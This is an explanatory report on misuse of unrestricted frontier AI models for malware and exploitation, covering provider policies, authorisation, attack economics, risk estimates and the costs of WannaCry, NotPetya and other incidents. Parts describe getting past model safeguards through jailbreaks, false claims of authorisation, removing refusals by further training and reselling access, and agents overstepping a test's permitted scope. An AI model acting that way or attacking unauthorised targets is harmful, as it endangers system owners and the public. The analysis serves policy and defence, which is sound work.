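# Misuse risks of unrestricted frontier AI models that write malware and automate exploitation

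## What providers restrict and what the terms mean

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, write software well, including software for breaking into computers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three leading developers, therefore limit who may use their models for such work. Most customers can have a model repair code or explain a security problem. The limits apply when an answer would help someone enter, spy on or disable a computer without its owner's consent. An unrestricted model will do this harmful work for its user because it never had safeguards, someone removed them, or they do not apply to that user. The harms at issue are unauthorised access, mass compromise (one campaign that breaks into many systems, usually because they share a weakness) and attacks on critical infrastructure (systems a society depends on, such as power, water, health care and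 transport).

### How an intrusion proceeds

An attacker begins by finding a target. They may study one organisation, its staff and the machines it exposes to the internet, or search the internet for any machine running a program with a known vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that an attacker can use to break in. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw. Security specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know about it, which means no fix exists. Attackers can still use older vulnerabilities because a published fix protects only the owners who install it. A stolen password or a convincing email to an employee is also often enough to get in without a software flaw.

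The first machine an attacker breaks into is seldom the one they want, so they look for more passwords, try to gain an administrator's rights (privilege escalation) and move on to other machines in the network (lateral movement). The final step, and the goal of the attack, is to steal or damage something, for example by copying customer records or encrypting a company's files and demanding money for the key. Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take control of a computer without its owner's consent, and attackers can use it at any of these stages. Ransomware encrypts the files, while other malware only keeps a way in open so the attacker can return.

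MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' methods, is more detailed than the outline above. It sorts methods under 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to final impact, and Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used it in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* to classify misuse of Anthropic's Claude models. The simpler outline is still enough to show where AI makes a difference. A model that only answers questions produces text, and a person still has to run the code, read the error message and decide what to try next. An agent is a model that does this itself, carrying out a task in many steps by using tools and reading the results. It needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Guru and colleagues, who call the harness "scaffolding", expect it to become what separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest as more attackers use AI for individual techniques.

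### The three restricted activities

Providers restrict three activities, which overlap in practice: writing malware, automated exploitation, and operating attack tools against systems the user does not own. In automated exploitation, a model finds a vulnerability, builds the exploit and uses it with little human work. Because thousands of machines may run the same program, one working exploit can compromise every one that hasn't been patched. Whether the third activity is misuse depends on the target, since professional testers use many of the same tools every day. An arbitrary target is any system the user names or the model finds, and a model that will attack one does so without checking that the user has the owner's permission.

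The published policies word these limits quite differently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, effective 12 November 2026, has a section on compromising computers and networks that lists eight kinds of prohibited conduct. Anthropic announced that section in its *Usage Policy update* (2025), citing the rapid progress of agents, including its own, and the potential for malware and abuse at scale. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, of 8 December 2026, added a ban on developing new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, cover the whole subject in one clause. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has three short lines under a security heading.

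| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | Bans creating or distributing "malware, ransomware, or other types of malicious code" | Does not use the word; bans "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Bans generating or distributing content that facilitates malware |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Bans discovering or exploiting them "without authorization of the system owner", and building tools to compromise many systems at scale | Bans "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property" | Does not name it; bans content that facilitates abuse of, harm to or disruption of others' services |
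| Attacking systems the user does not own | Bans gaining unauthorised access, by technical attack or by deceiving people | Same clause as above | Same line as above |
| Owner's permission | Exempts work on the user's own systems or with the owner's authorisation | No mention in the general policy | No mention |

The providers' terms differ on whether a tester hired by a company may break into its network. Anthropic expressly exempts this work, as well as work within a bug bounty programme (a standing offer to reward outsiders who report flaws), provided it is legal. OpenAI's clause, read literally, forbids it, because the tester breaches another's system. The permission is in a separate help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which describes OpenAI's programme for security professionals. Members of that programme must accept a Cyber Abuse Policy under which dual-use work counts as abuse if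 the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or goes beyond it. A tester using Google's models has to rely on Google's general power to make exceptions, for instance for scientific purposes or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

Anthropic's rules prohibit even well-meaning researchers from discovering vulnerabilities in a website without the owner's permission, unless the owner has published a policy that invites such reports. The shorter policies of OpenAI and Google do not mention discovery, and it is hard to say whether harmless probing would count as "compromise" or "interference". Anthropic also has a separate section on critical infrastructure, whose list includes power grids, water treatment and medical devices. OpenAI's policy mentions critical infrastructure only in a rule against automating high-stakes actions without human review.

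The companies probably still mean much the same thing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) lists malware creation and unauthorised testing among the behaviour OpenAI already prohibited. In its terms for government customers, OpenAI interprets its usage policies as ruling out unauthorised access, credential theft and the deployment or improvement of malware. Google has a second policy, for cloud customers, that does name unauthorised access and the distribution of viruses. The real difference is how much a user can learn from each company's main policy alone. Only Anthropic's makes clear whether a contract from the system's owner is enough to permit testing.

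Agents also raise the question of who is responsible when they break the terms without the user asking them to. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists examples of forbidden conduct, including installing a backdoor without authorisation and using another person's stored credentials to get into their account.

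### Dual use and the authorisation problem

Security specialists call work dual use when it serves both defenders and attackers. For example, the owner of a server might ask a model to check the server for flaws to fix, while a thief might ask for the same check to find a way in. The two requests can be worded identically, and a good answer to either can be the same list of weaknesses, with the most serious first.

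OpenAI notes that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could lead to either a repair or a break-in. The only word that indicates which one the user intends is "my", which a user can write whether or not it is true. Requests that don't mention security can be ambiguous too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes accounts the company shut down for supporting malware work. Many of their requests concerned topics that honest programmers also ask about routinely, such as browser extensions and debugging.

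Authorisation, the system owner's permission, separates a security test from a crime. It is recorded in a signed contract, a company's list of its own machines or an email from the head of IT. A model usually has access to none of these, only to what the user types and, if it is working as an agent, what its tools return. It is easy to falsely claim to own a server, and not much harder to forge a letter of permission. Even technical proof that the user controls the machine would not establish authorisation, because a successful intruder controls it too.

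A tester who is allowed to attack a company's website might also not have permission to touch its payroll system, which is why OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy covers work "in excess of granted authorization". A human tester's contract sets out these limits. An agent that moves from machine to machine has to stay within the same limits at every step, including on machines that nobody knew about when the job began. Some of these machines may belong to a supplier or a customer who never agreed to the test.

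Providers cannot establish from a conversation alone whether a security test is authorised, so they look for evidence elsewhere. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets security professionals apply for looser safeguards. Individuals show a government-issued photo ID, and organisations give their business registration number. A company's in-house attack team seeking the model's help with offensive work must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These checks provide much better evidence than a claim typed into a chat window, and they make lying riskier. But they are evidence about the applicant and do not show whether a particular target address is on the approved list.

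The other approach is to consider how often a kind of request turns out to be malicious. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* classed ransomware code and bulk data theft as "prohibited use" because they have little or no defensive purpose. It classed exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools as "high risk dual use". Anthropic blocked these by default too, but verified defenders could apply to have the block lifted. Because this approach relies on probabilities, it will misjudge some users. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy, which tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

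In the current version of the programme, Anthropic bars some uses in every tier of access, whatever the applicant can prove. These are denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also bars any request that states a malicious intent, though this rule can't catch users who hide their intent.

### Ways a model can be unrestricted

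The term "unrestricted AI" covers at least three situations, which differ in who can access the model and whether anyone can revoke that access.

A developer's internal version is the most capable. A company adds safeguards to a model it already has, so for a time it has the model without them. It also has good reason to keep such a version for testing, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. Employees and invited testers can use this version, but the public cannot unless an insider abuses that access or an outsider steals the model.

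Developers also loosen some versions for vetted customers, and these fall between this and the public product. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026 after training it to find zero-days and to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests. Google lists a "Cyber Permissive" version of its Gemini 4 Argon model and monitors its use for abuse. These models are less restricted, but they are not "unrestricted". OpenAI warns members of its programme that approval does not remove every safeguard or refusal.

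Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, run it on private machines and alter it, and further training can weaken or remove its habit of refusing. The developer cannot close a user's account, read records of use or recall the copies. In February 2026 OpenAI expected that many models with real ability in this field, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. A rival can also train a new model on the answers of a safeguarded one, which, as OpenAI puts it, "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". OpenAI forbids this for competing models, and Anthropic requires prior permission for any training on its models' outputs. Particle News' *Google flags state hackers' use of Gemini* mentions one such attempt, a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reproducing the reasoning of Google's model.

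In the remaining situation, the user misuses an ordinary commercial model with its safeguards in place. Some users get round the safeguards by deception, for example by posing as an authorised tester or using a jailbreak (an instruction crafted to make a model ignore its rules). Others use a stolen account or key. If the account belongs to a vetted security firm, the thief also gets that firm's looser safeguards. Anthropic prohibits jailbreaks, the use of stolen payment methods and the unauthorised resale of access, which suggests that such a trade exists. Particle News reports that Google's investigators found some criminal toolkits, advertised as purpose-built AIs, passing their customers' requests to commercial models, including Gemini.

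Requests made through such a toolkit run on the provider's computers, though buyers may believe they have an unrestricted model. An automated misuse classifier or a human investigator may detect the requests and cut off the account. Providers' reports of misuse are based on this traffic. They don't cover altered open-weight models run on private machines, because the developers can't see that use.

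## The argument for restriction and attempts to put numbers on it

The case for restricting these models is mainly that it would help keep the skilled labour needed for attacks scarce. Breaking into a company's network has usually taken someone who can find a weakness, get an exploit to work and improvise when the network differs from what they expected. Few people can do this well, and most of them can earn a good living legally. An unrestricted model does part of the same work for the price of running it, and its user can run many copies at once. If a shortage of skilled people has kept attacks down, such models should let more people attack and let each of them attack more targets. They should also put at risk the small firms and private individuals whom skilled criminals used to ignore because attacking them cost more than it could bring in.

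Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, worked this argument out in detail in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025). They observe that attackers have had to choose between depth and breadth. A gang can spend months on one bank or send the same crude attack to millions of people, but it cannot give each person as much attention as the bank. A large language model (LLM) can read each victim's files and adapt to what it finds, which would remove the need to choose.

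To test this, they had models search half a million emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for passwords and other secrets. The best result was over 600 passwords, with more than 95% of the finds correct. A conventional scanning tool found about half as many, and nearly a third of its finds were wrong. But running a model over the whole collection cost $60 to $100, against $1.50 for the tool, so the model was worth using only if a stolen password was worth more than about 40 cents. Carlini and colleagues expected prices to fall enough to make the model worthwhile. In May 2025 they also thought models were poor at finding vulnerabilities. Models have since become much better at it, which strengthens their argument.

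### The break-even rule

Criminals who want money have to make a profit, and this rules out many attacks that would work technically. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a paper from Microsoft's research division, put the condition simply: the average gain from an attack must exceed its cost, with failed attacks included in the average. For a single attempt, let p be the chance of success, G the gain if it succeeds and C the cost of trying. The attempt pays when

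p × G > C, or equivalently G > C / p.

In an invented example, one attempt in ten succeeds and each costs $2,000 in skilled work. The attacker spends an average of $20,000 per success, so an attack is only worthwhile if the victim will yield more than that. If a model cuts the cost of an attempt to $20 and the success rate stays the same, the threshold falls to $200, and the attacker can profit from corner shops as well as mid-sized companies.

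This leaves out the cost of turning a break-in into money, which Herley insists must be counted. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that this costs $5,000 for each successful attack and that the model does not reduce it. The threshold is then $25,000 without the model and $5,200 with it. The same hundredfold cut in the cost of an attempt now lowers the threshold only about fivefold, and the corner shop is probably safe again. The strength of the labour argument therefore depends on how much of an attacker's spending goes on work that a model can do.

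The rule also explains why attackers have concentrated on popular software. Much of the cost of an exploit doesn't depend on how many people use the program. Carlini and colleagues note that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so the smaller program has rarely been worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) extends this argument to infrastructure, some of which runs on obscure components that hardly anyone maintains. Obscurity has given these components some protection, which they lose once a model can study them cheaply.

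Attackers can also tolerate an unreliable model. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a tenth of attempted exploits fail because the model has imagined a vulnerability, the attacker loses a tenth of the income and carries on. This seems right for attacks on thousands of small targets. The argument is less convincing for an attack on a single well-guarded target, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

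### What cheap labour does not change

The labour argument assumes that a lack of skill keeps people out of cybercrime. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years, and found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that it had lowered the barrier to entry. Beginners got more use out of ready-made attack scripts than AI coding tools, and most of those who did benefit from AI could already program. Forum users mainly adopted AI for spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

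Part of the explanation is that criminals had dealt with the shortage of skill long before these models existed. Since the 2000s they have been able to rent attack tools, buy access to networks that someone else has broken into, and pay for technical support, so a beginner with a little money did not need a model. Hughes and colleagues argue that administration, customer management and cashing out are harder to scale than code, and they found almost no discussion of using agents for these tasks.

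The study is good evidence about ordinary cybercrime up to the end of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about organised gangs and states, which it leaves out, and about the stronger models of 2026. It is also hard to use against restrictions, because Hughes and colleagues partly credit the models' safeguards for the lack of harm.

Getting paid is a separate difficulty. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can make only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. Ransomware gangs avoid the banks by demanding cryptocurrency, but they still depend on victims agreeing to pay. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports figures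 from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50% in 2025, while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%. Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expected the total to reach $900 million, close to 2024's $892 million.

That should discourage gangs from expanding, but victims have to rebuild their systems whether or not they pay. The break-even rule predicts which attacks a criminal will attempt, but it does not measure the harm, which can be several times the criminal's gain.

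Criminals have difficulty choosing whom to attack because they cannot see in advance who will both fall for an attack and be worth robbing. Herley gives the example of an attacker who needs one attack in 20 to succeed when only one person in 10,000 is a suitable victim. The attacker has to find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among suitable victims as among everyone else, and such traits are rare. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives a simpler example. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally let an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts are worth.

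This is the old limit that AI seems most likely to weaken. Herley classed any attack that needs separate effort for each victim as impossible to scale, but a model can supply that effort cheaply. It can look up the name of each victim's dog, for example. Attackers can also tolerate more bad guesses when each attempt costs less. If the cost of an attack fell a hundredfold, Herley's attacker could get by with one success in 2,000, and by the same arithmetic the trait would need to be only five times as common among suitable victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who put effort into each victim have had to look for people of visibly above-average wealth, which they would no longer need to do if that effort became cheap enough.

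Fear of arrest and the small number of serious criminals also limit attacks. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* counted 71 active ransomware groups, down from a peak of 85 in the third quarter of 2025. The ten largest accounted for 71% of the victims named on the gangs' websites. This concentration gives the police a short list of targets. But the number of criminals limits the number of attacks only while each attack takes up a criminal's time, so 71 groups may be enough to do much more damage if agents take over the work that now needs a person's attention.

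Ransomware attackers get in more often through email than by exploiting software. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the security company Sophos, found that malicious email and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over access) caused half of ransomware incidents. Exploited vulnerabilities caused 18%, down from 32% a year earlier. A model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities would therefore speed up the less common method, though models also write persuasive emails.

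Some attackers, such as vandals and political activists, are not seeking profit. They succeed once a website is down, and they have no money to launder. For those with few skills, a capable model could remove the main obstacle. States already employ skilled people and can easily afford attacks, so Carlini and colleagues expected the models of 2025 to give them little uplift.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that past cybercrime is poor evidence of how likely the worst attacks are. Most of it was done for profit, and criminals tend to avoid the heavily defended systems that many financial firms share, because there are easier ways to make money and a big attack attracts the police. A state that is preparing to cause disruption and is indifferent to expense or risk may choose exactly those systems. Collecting more records of profit-driven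 crime would therefore not help.

### Attack against defence

Defenders can use the same models. A software company can have one search its code before release and fix the flaws it finds before attackers can use them. If searching became cheap enough, this might favour defenders in the long run, because attackers would have to keep finding new flaws as defenders fixed the old ones.

An attacker can use a newly discovered vulnerability as soon as the exploit works, but the software's maker has to write and test a fix before owners can install it. Some owners take months to do so, and some never do. A model that speeds up discovery equally for both sides therefore helps attackers more, unless repairs speed up as well. The delay is longest for hospital equipment and industrial controls, which owners cannot easily switch off for an update. This delay is also the best argument for giving trusted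 defenders access to a new model before everyone else, since a head start helps most when repairs are slow.

AI can also weaken existing defences. Much automatic detection works by recognising material that criminals reuse, such as the text of a scam email or the layout of a fraudulent website. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model can make every copy different.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) treats the contest as a game in which attackers direct their AI at whatever defences they meet. The more attackers invest in adapting, the less protection defenders get for each dollar they spend on AI. Attackers have always adapted to defences, but on this account AI changes how much adapting costs. The reasoning is plausible, but the paper assumes the loss of effectiveness in its equations. It shows what would follow if attackers adapt in this way, but not how large the effect is in practice.

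### Estimates of the added damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put the argument into dollars. The team came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing the risks of AI, and a number of universities, companies and research institutes. They described nine kinds of attack, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's best unit, and estimated the yearly losses from each as

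number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Their most detailed case is ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. Without AI, they assumed 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year. They estimated a 6.4% chance of success by splitting an attack into steps using the ATT&CK database and multiplying the chances of getting through each one. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. That gives roughly 128 successful attacks and $102 million in losses a year. Only $165,000 of the damage per attack is ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't. The other $650,000 is the cost of recovery, so the victim loses about five times what the attacker gains.

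They then asked experts how these numbers would change if attackers had AI of a given ability. They measured ability with two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), Cybench and BountyBench, and in effect asked how many groups would attack, how often, and with what success if a model could solve a particular problem. They approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine gave a best guess and a plausible range for each number, discussed their answers in a workshop, and then answered again.

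The process took so much work that the nine experts covered only ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five invented experts. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware case for comparison. They combined the answers by computer, drawing from the ranges 100,000 times. The table gives the simulated experts' results for the ransomware case, with the most likely value followed by the range that held 90% of the draws.

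| Ransomware against small firms | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest benchmark problems used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Total losses per year | not comparable | $103 million ($8.8 million to $1.75 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

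The $103 million and the earlier $102 million were calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The earlier figure is the product of four best guesses, while the later one is the peak of a very lopsided spread of results. When Murray and colleagues compared averages calculated in the same way, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected losses in seven of the nine cases, including this one. The largest increase was in the amateur's invoice fraud, which starts with a phishing email.

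The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder attackers who were already skilled. Some of that apparent fall comes from the method, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages.

The ranges in the table are wide. For the AI of October 2025, the top of the range for total losses is about 200 times the bottom. The nine human experts predicted a larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did for the same case, in places more than ten times as large. Their answers were also not very consistent. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they had been shown, and another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark problem was. With nine volunteers, one or two people like this can shift the result. Murray and colleagues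 advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The experts' reasons are probably more useful than their totals. Some thought that AI would let a gang make many more attempts, because finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits takes up most of its time. Others replied that a gang might not want to, since more attacks attract more attention. Several doubted that AI would bring in many new gangs. Established ransomware operations only work with newcomers they have accepted, and one of them, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also expected ransoms to still depend on what the victim could afford. The simulated experts gave similar reasons, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor to the change in any of the nine cases.

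The estimates support the labour argument on one point. In them, AI increases the number of ransomware attackers who target small firms and has little effect on the number who target large ones, much as the break-even rule would predict. However, the estimates are the opinions of simulated experts, who may have been applying the same rule.

The model has several limitations that could change its totals substantially. It leaves out defenders' responses, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it also handles rare disasters badly, because people find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average. Finally, it assumes that attackers can use the AI without restriction. Murray and colleagues did not multiply the results by the chance of an attacker getting such access, because jailbreaks still worked on the leading models. The estimates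 therefore don't measure how much damage a provider prevents by restricting its model, which would also depend on what attackers could do with the alternatives.

The figures are also more than a year old. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos models had an unprecedented ability to find software vulnerabilities. The table's right-hand column is probably now the better guide, and even its figures may be too low if the human experts were more accurate than the simulated ones. One input no longer has to rest on opinion, because investigators have measured what a real AI-run campaign cost its operator.

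### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the leaders of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning, which the US National Security Agency published as the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed what the industry was prepared for and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They said that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use.

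The statement supports none of this with data, tests or incidents. The six officials who signed it have access to secret intelligence and may well know more than they could publish, but outsiders cannot check. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) linked the warning to concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might catch up with American AI, though the statement names no country. Its headline put AI-powered attacks in the future, but the agencies wrote that adversaries were already using AI.

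The statement's forecast is backed by little more than the authority of its signatories. Its advice is easier to judge because it would make sense even if the forecast were wrong. The agencies told organisations to install fixes faster, disconnect systems that do not need to be online, replace software that its maker no longer supports and rehearse their response to a break-in. They admitted that none of this was new. They addressed the advice to the people who run organisations, and did not ask AI companies to restrict who may use their models.

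## What large cyberattacks cost before AI agents

Murray and colleagues' model works poorly for rare disasters, which probably cause a large part of the damage from cyberattacks. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020), a study of extreme incidents, found a median loss of $47 million. Just over a quarter of the incidents cost more than $100 million, and five cost $1 billion or more. The best-documented disasters show how much harm attackers could do before they had AI agents.

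### Malware that spread by itself

WannaCry was ransomware that spread between computers without human help. In May 2017 it locked more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to a White House count reported in MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017). *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for the British Parliament, gives a lower count of over 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It also contains the fullest account of what happened to one victim, the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

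WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the NHS's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulances, although the attackers had not singled out the NHS. It locked staff out of their devices at 34 of these trusts. The other 46 reported no infection but were still disrupted, many because they had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution. The malware also infected 595 family doctors' practices, and five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true total was over 19,000. The disruption lasted about a week. It could have been much worse if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" on the first evening, which stopped WannaCry from locking more machines.

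The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimated that the WannaCry attack cost the NHS £92 million, with £19 million in lost care and £73 million in computer support. Officials calculated the lost care by assuming that the attack had disrupted 1% of care for a week, and the computer support from the size of each organisation and how badly it was disrupted. They relied on estimates because nobody had collected the data during the attack, and the department thought collecting it afterwards would cost too much.

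*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records instead. It found that admissions at infected trusts fell by about 6% during the week of the attack, and valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million. This is better evidence than the department's 1% assumption, but it covers much less because it leaves out family doctors and all the repair work. One London trust, Barts Health, put its own loss at about £4.8 million, including the cost of experts it hired. The repair bill, which makes up four-fifths of the official total, is still a rough guess.

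Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, but they call deaths a crude measure of harm. A late cancer diagnosis, for example, would not show up in that week's figures, and hospitals cancelled at least 139 urgent appointments for patients who might have had cancer. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a later study of English hospitals, found that those affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index that year. This was a side result, and it does not show that the attack was the cause, because hospitals that neglected their computers may have had other problems too.

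Estimates of WannaCry's worldwide cost are much weaker. CBS News reported in *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* that Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, at first suggested $4 billion, while others expected hundreds of millions. Gallin (2017) reported in *Re/insurance to take minimal share of $8 billion WannaCry economic loss* that Cyence's figure had doubled by 23 May. Spread over 300,000 infected computers, $8 billion is nearly $27,000 each, which seems high even allowing for organisations that lost money by shutting down uninfected systems.

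NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The attackers planted the malware in accounting software that companies in Ukraine used for their tax returns. It demanded payment like ransomware, but its makers had no way of keeping track of the decryption keys, because they wanted to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices rather than collect ransoms. Multinational companies with Ukrainian branches used the same software, and NotPetya spread through their internal networks to other countries. At the drug company Merck, it infected roughly 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and over 40,000 in the end, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*.

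Economists at the US Federal Reserve collected the losses that eight listed companies reported. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, give these figures:

| Company | Reported cost | Main disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $670 million | Manufacturing, research and sales; it could not fill some vaccine orders |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | Its European business; customers still faced delays six weeks later |
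| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | Port terminals; staff reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days |
| Mondelez (food) | $180 million | Its worldwide logistics |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing at several sites |
| Nuance (software) | $92 million | Dictation and transcription services for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Email, for days, at various sites |
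| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Limited, because it had not fully joined up its systems |

These losses add up to about $1.8 billion. To measure the damage to the companies' customers, Crosignani and colleagues compared, for example, a manufacturer that shipped its goods through Maersk to one of similar size, in the same country and industry, that did not buy from any of the eight. Operating profit at the affected customers fell by 1.3% of total assets relative to the others, about a quarter of what a typical company in the sample earned. From this they made what they consider a conservative estimate that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies that NotPetya hit directly.

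It is fairly clear that customers suffered, but not how much. Given the study's standard error, the fall in profit could have been anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.5% of assets. The news service MLex reported a $15 billion loss to customers, apparently based on an earlier draft of the study.

The two losses add up to about $9 billion, close to the "as much as $10 billion" that CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites from unnamed estimates. The match is weak support for the total, because the Federal Reserve study leaves out every company in Ukraine, the country that suffered most. The security company ESET put Ukraine's share of the damage at 80%, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but it was probably counting infected computers rather than money. If the eight companies' $1.8 billion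 were the other 20% of direct losses, Ukraine would have lost over $7 billion, or roughly 6% of its yearly output.

NotPetya also reached hospitals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* describes its effect on Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites. Staff lost access to the computer systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week, and to administrative systems for almost a month. Prosecutors called this a threat to public health but reported no deaths.

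### When one company stops

In May 2021, a ransomware attack hit a single company, Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States. The criminals got in with the password to an old remote-access account. Colonial itself halted the pipeline before the ransomware could spread to the systems that run it, according to Fortune (2021). The pipeline restarted after five days.

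*Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack (2021)*, a summary by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, records that the governors of four states declared an emergency and some airports ran short of fuel. Drivers made the shortage worse by panic buying. TechTarget, a technology publisher, reports that some filled plastic bags with petrol, and a federal agency warned people to use proper containers.

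Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million. Officials later recovered 63.7 bitcoin, worth only $2.3 million by then because the price had fallen. Most accounts repeat the ransom figure, but it leaves out Colonial's lost business, the cost of the shortages and the price drivers paid for scarcer fuel. There seems to be no reliable estimate of the total cost.

The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 did far more financial damage. Change handles insurance claims and payments for a large share of American hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. Criminals used a stolen password to log in to a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity. After they encrypted Change's systems, its owner, UnitedHealth Group, disconnected the systems, and many of Change's customers could not get paid. Pharmacy claims were largely working again after about two weeks,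 but some other services took months to restore.

UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and put its own 2024 costs from the attack at about $3.1 billion, about 140 times the ransom. In Murray and colleagues' example of ransomware against small firms, the victim lost only about five times what the attacker gained. The $3.1 billion excludes losses to hospitals and doctors. UnitedHealth lent them about $9 billion to keep them running, which suggests the strain they were under but doesn't measure their losses, since most of that money was already due to them.

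The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024, and 74% said the attack on Change Healthcare had directly affected patient care, for instance by delaying approval for treatment. The association represents hospitals, so it had reason to stress the harm. The survey did not count injuries or deaths, so it cannot show how many patients were seriously harmed. The attackers also stole data on about 190 million people.

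### Attacks that cut off electricity

The attacks on Ukraine's power grid had the most direct physical effect and the shortest duration. In December 2015 attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies for up to six hours. A year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. American prosecutors blame both attacks and NotPetya on the same Russian military unit. They have charged six of its officers, who have not stood trial.

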